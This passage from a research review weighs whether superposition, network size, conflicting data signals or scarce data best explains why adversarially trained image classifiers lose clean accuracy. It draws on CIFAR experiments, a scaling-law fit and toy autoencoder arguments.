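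Prach and Lampert found a milder form of the same problem on CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components and trained networks on some of them. An ordinary network trained without the first 512 components still classified about 85% of test images correctly, although the remaining components hold only about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on just the first 16 components, which hold about 72% of the variance, reached about 43%. On images made from the first 16 components and those after the 512th, clean accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy was 35%.

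They also found that each doubling of the training set raised robust accuracy by about 5 points. The design of these robust networks limits how far any input change can move the output, which guarantees a minimum robust accuracy. The networks were not adversarially trained, so the numbers may not carry over exactly to networks that were. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses adversarial training, with every layer except the last attention layer frozen. More training images lowered both clean and robust error, although the trainable part of the network stayed the same size.

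### Networks that are too small

A network might also lose accuracy because it is too small to compute a robust decision rule, which is a different problem from having too few dimensions for its features. Mądry and colleagues found that robust classifiers need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones. In Prach and Lampert's task, the 22 larger inputs fit in 22 dimensions without overlap, but the rule that connects them to the label is an arbitrary table of 4.2 million entries, which only a very large network could store.

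Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that network size is the main limit, because deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images. Prach and Lampert found support for this in robust training, where their networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with guaranteed robustness, but did much worse on test images. They add that this shows only that the networks are large enough for the data now available. With far more data, they expect larger networks to help.

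Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of size and data together. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and modelled the loss as

loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. They estimate that N and D should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. By this estimate, the most robust earlier network, which had 267 million parameters, was trained on too few images. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters and more images reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point higher than the earlier network.

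So size and data both limit robust networks. The result is weaker evidence about clean accuracy, because the loss in the formula mixes clean and attacked images, and there are no ordinary networks trained on the same data for comparison. More size and data would also improve clean accuracy in ordinary networks, so the gap between ordinary and robust networks could shrink, stay the same or grow.

### What superposition alone would predict

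The explanations differ in what they predict when one thing changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Superposition | Network too small | Conflict in the data | Too little data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layers, same data | gap closes once layers are wide enough | gap closes | gap stays | gap stays |
| More data, same network | gap stays | gap stays | gap stays | gap closes |
| Less superposition, no attacks | same loss as from adversarial training | no clear prediction | no loss | no loss |

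If adversarial training reduces how many features a layer can hold per dimension, the resulting gap in features can grow with width before it closes. Suppose a task has 100 useful features, and a layer can hold 2.5 features per dimension after ordinary training and 2 after adversarial training. With 20 dimensions, the ordinary network represents 50 features and the robust one 40. With 40 dimensions, the numbers are 100 and 80, so the gap grows from 10 to 20. The gap closes once the layer has room for every useful feature at the lower packing density, which in this example happens at 50 dimensions.

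The available evidence doesn't show that giving up features explains the loss of clean accuracy. In Second Look Research's vision transformers, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the bottleneck had a dimension for every class, but raised it when the bottleneck was narrowest. This is evidence against a shortage of dimensions at the bottleneck as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a shortage in earlier layers. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a ResNet-34 lost 20 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, although a standard ResNet-34 has 512 channels in its last stage for only ten classes.

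Layers with spare capacity are generally a problem for this explanation. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* suggests that sacrificing capacity could cause the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but it also finds that wide networks on simple tasks gain features under adversarial training. If such a network still loses clean accuracy, a drop in the number of features in those layers can't be the cause. The early layers of the ResNet-18s did lose features, so a shortage is more plausible there.

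The gap is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't favour crowding over two other explanations that also predict it. Crowding would widen the gap because 100 classes probably need more features than ten. A shortage of data would also widen it, and CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class. Telling similar classes apart may also depend more on details that an attacker can easily change.

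### Which features should go first

If dimensions are scarce, the network should first drop the features that are least useful to represent. These include rare features, because an attacker can disturb a feature's output even on the many inputs where it is absent. For this reason, the attack budget above which the network should drop one feature of an antipodal pair fell from 0.16 at p = 0.1 to 0.06 at p = 0.01 in the earlier calculation.

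Unlike rarity, low importance doesn't move the threshold for a feature that has a dimension to itself. In an antipodal pair, however, representing the unimportant feature makes its important partner more vulnerable to attack. If both features have p = 0.1 but errors in one count only a tenth as much, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.03 instead of 0.16. Low importance makes a feature easier to lose only when it shares a dimension, so importance is a better test of superposition than rarity.

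A shortage of data would also remove rare features first, because they have the fewest training examples. Elimadi's experiment with strong and weak features doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, since the attacker could overwhelm the weak features whether or not they shared dimensions. Average accuracies for image classifiers, such as Bunzel's, can't show whether the extra mistakes fall on images that depend on rare features.

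### Less superposition without attacks

If clean accuracy falls because features are lost, any other method that removes the same features should lower it by the same amount. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to control superposition directly in real networks, so they could not test this.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, may offer a partial test of this explanation. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* finds that dropout reduces the number of effective features. Dropout also often improves accuracy on new data. If it can reduce effective features as much as adversarial training does without a similar loss of clean accuracy, the number of features can't explain the loss. Testing this would require comparing clean accuracy at matched feature counts, and the counts would have to measure the same thing under both kinds of training.

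Tsipras and colleagues made linear classifiers more robust but less accurate by leaving out pixels weakly correlated with the label, without training on any attacks. The superposition explanation predicts the same effect from leaving out features. These classifiers had no superposition, however, so a similar result in a deep network would show that the features matter for accuracy, but not that crowding caused their loss.

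The results on data are the hardest for the superposition explanation to account for. Adding unlabelled images to the same network's training recovered two-fifths of the clean-accuracy gap and raised robust accuracy by 12.7 points. If the network's dimensions had set the limit, it could not have improved on both. Dimensions may still limit what a network could achieve with unlimited data, with networks trained on 50,000 images falling far below that limit. This is consistent with the evidence, but then superposition can explain at most the part of the gap that more data doesn't remove.

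### Why a reconstruction task can't settle it

Toy autoencoders use clean reconstruction loss in place of clean accuracy, but a feature can matter little for reconstruction and still be useful for classification. In Prach and Lampert's experiment, the components after the first 512 hold 2% of the variance, so dropping them would barely increase an autoencoder's reconstruction loss, but it would remove a signal strong enough for a classifier to label 85% of the images correctly.

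A classifier can also drop most of its features and keep most of its accuracy. With the 10,000 weak features in the example by Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that uses only 2,500 of them is still right 93% of the time, compared with 99.9% when it uses all of them. Accuracy falls by only about 7 points because the features all carry evidence about the same label. In the toy autoencoders, the features are independent and the network must reconstruct each one, so dropping three-quarters of them loses about three-quarters of the variance.

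The toy setting also rules out the rival explanations by design. A program generates the data, so examples never run short. There are no labels, so weak and strong evidence can't point to different answers. Gorton and Lewis's network has five times as many features as dimensions, so it can't give each feature its own dimension. The experiment can show how a layer with too few dimensions responds to attacks, but it assumes that shortage, which would have to be demonstrated in image classifiers to support the superposition explanation.
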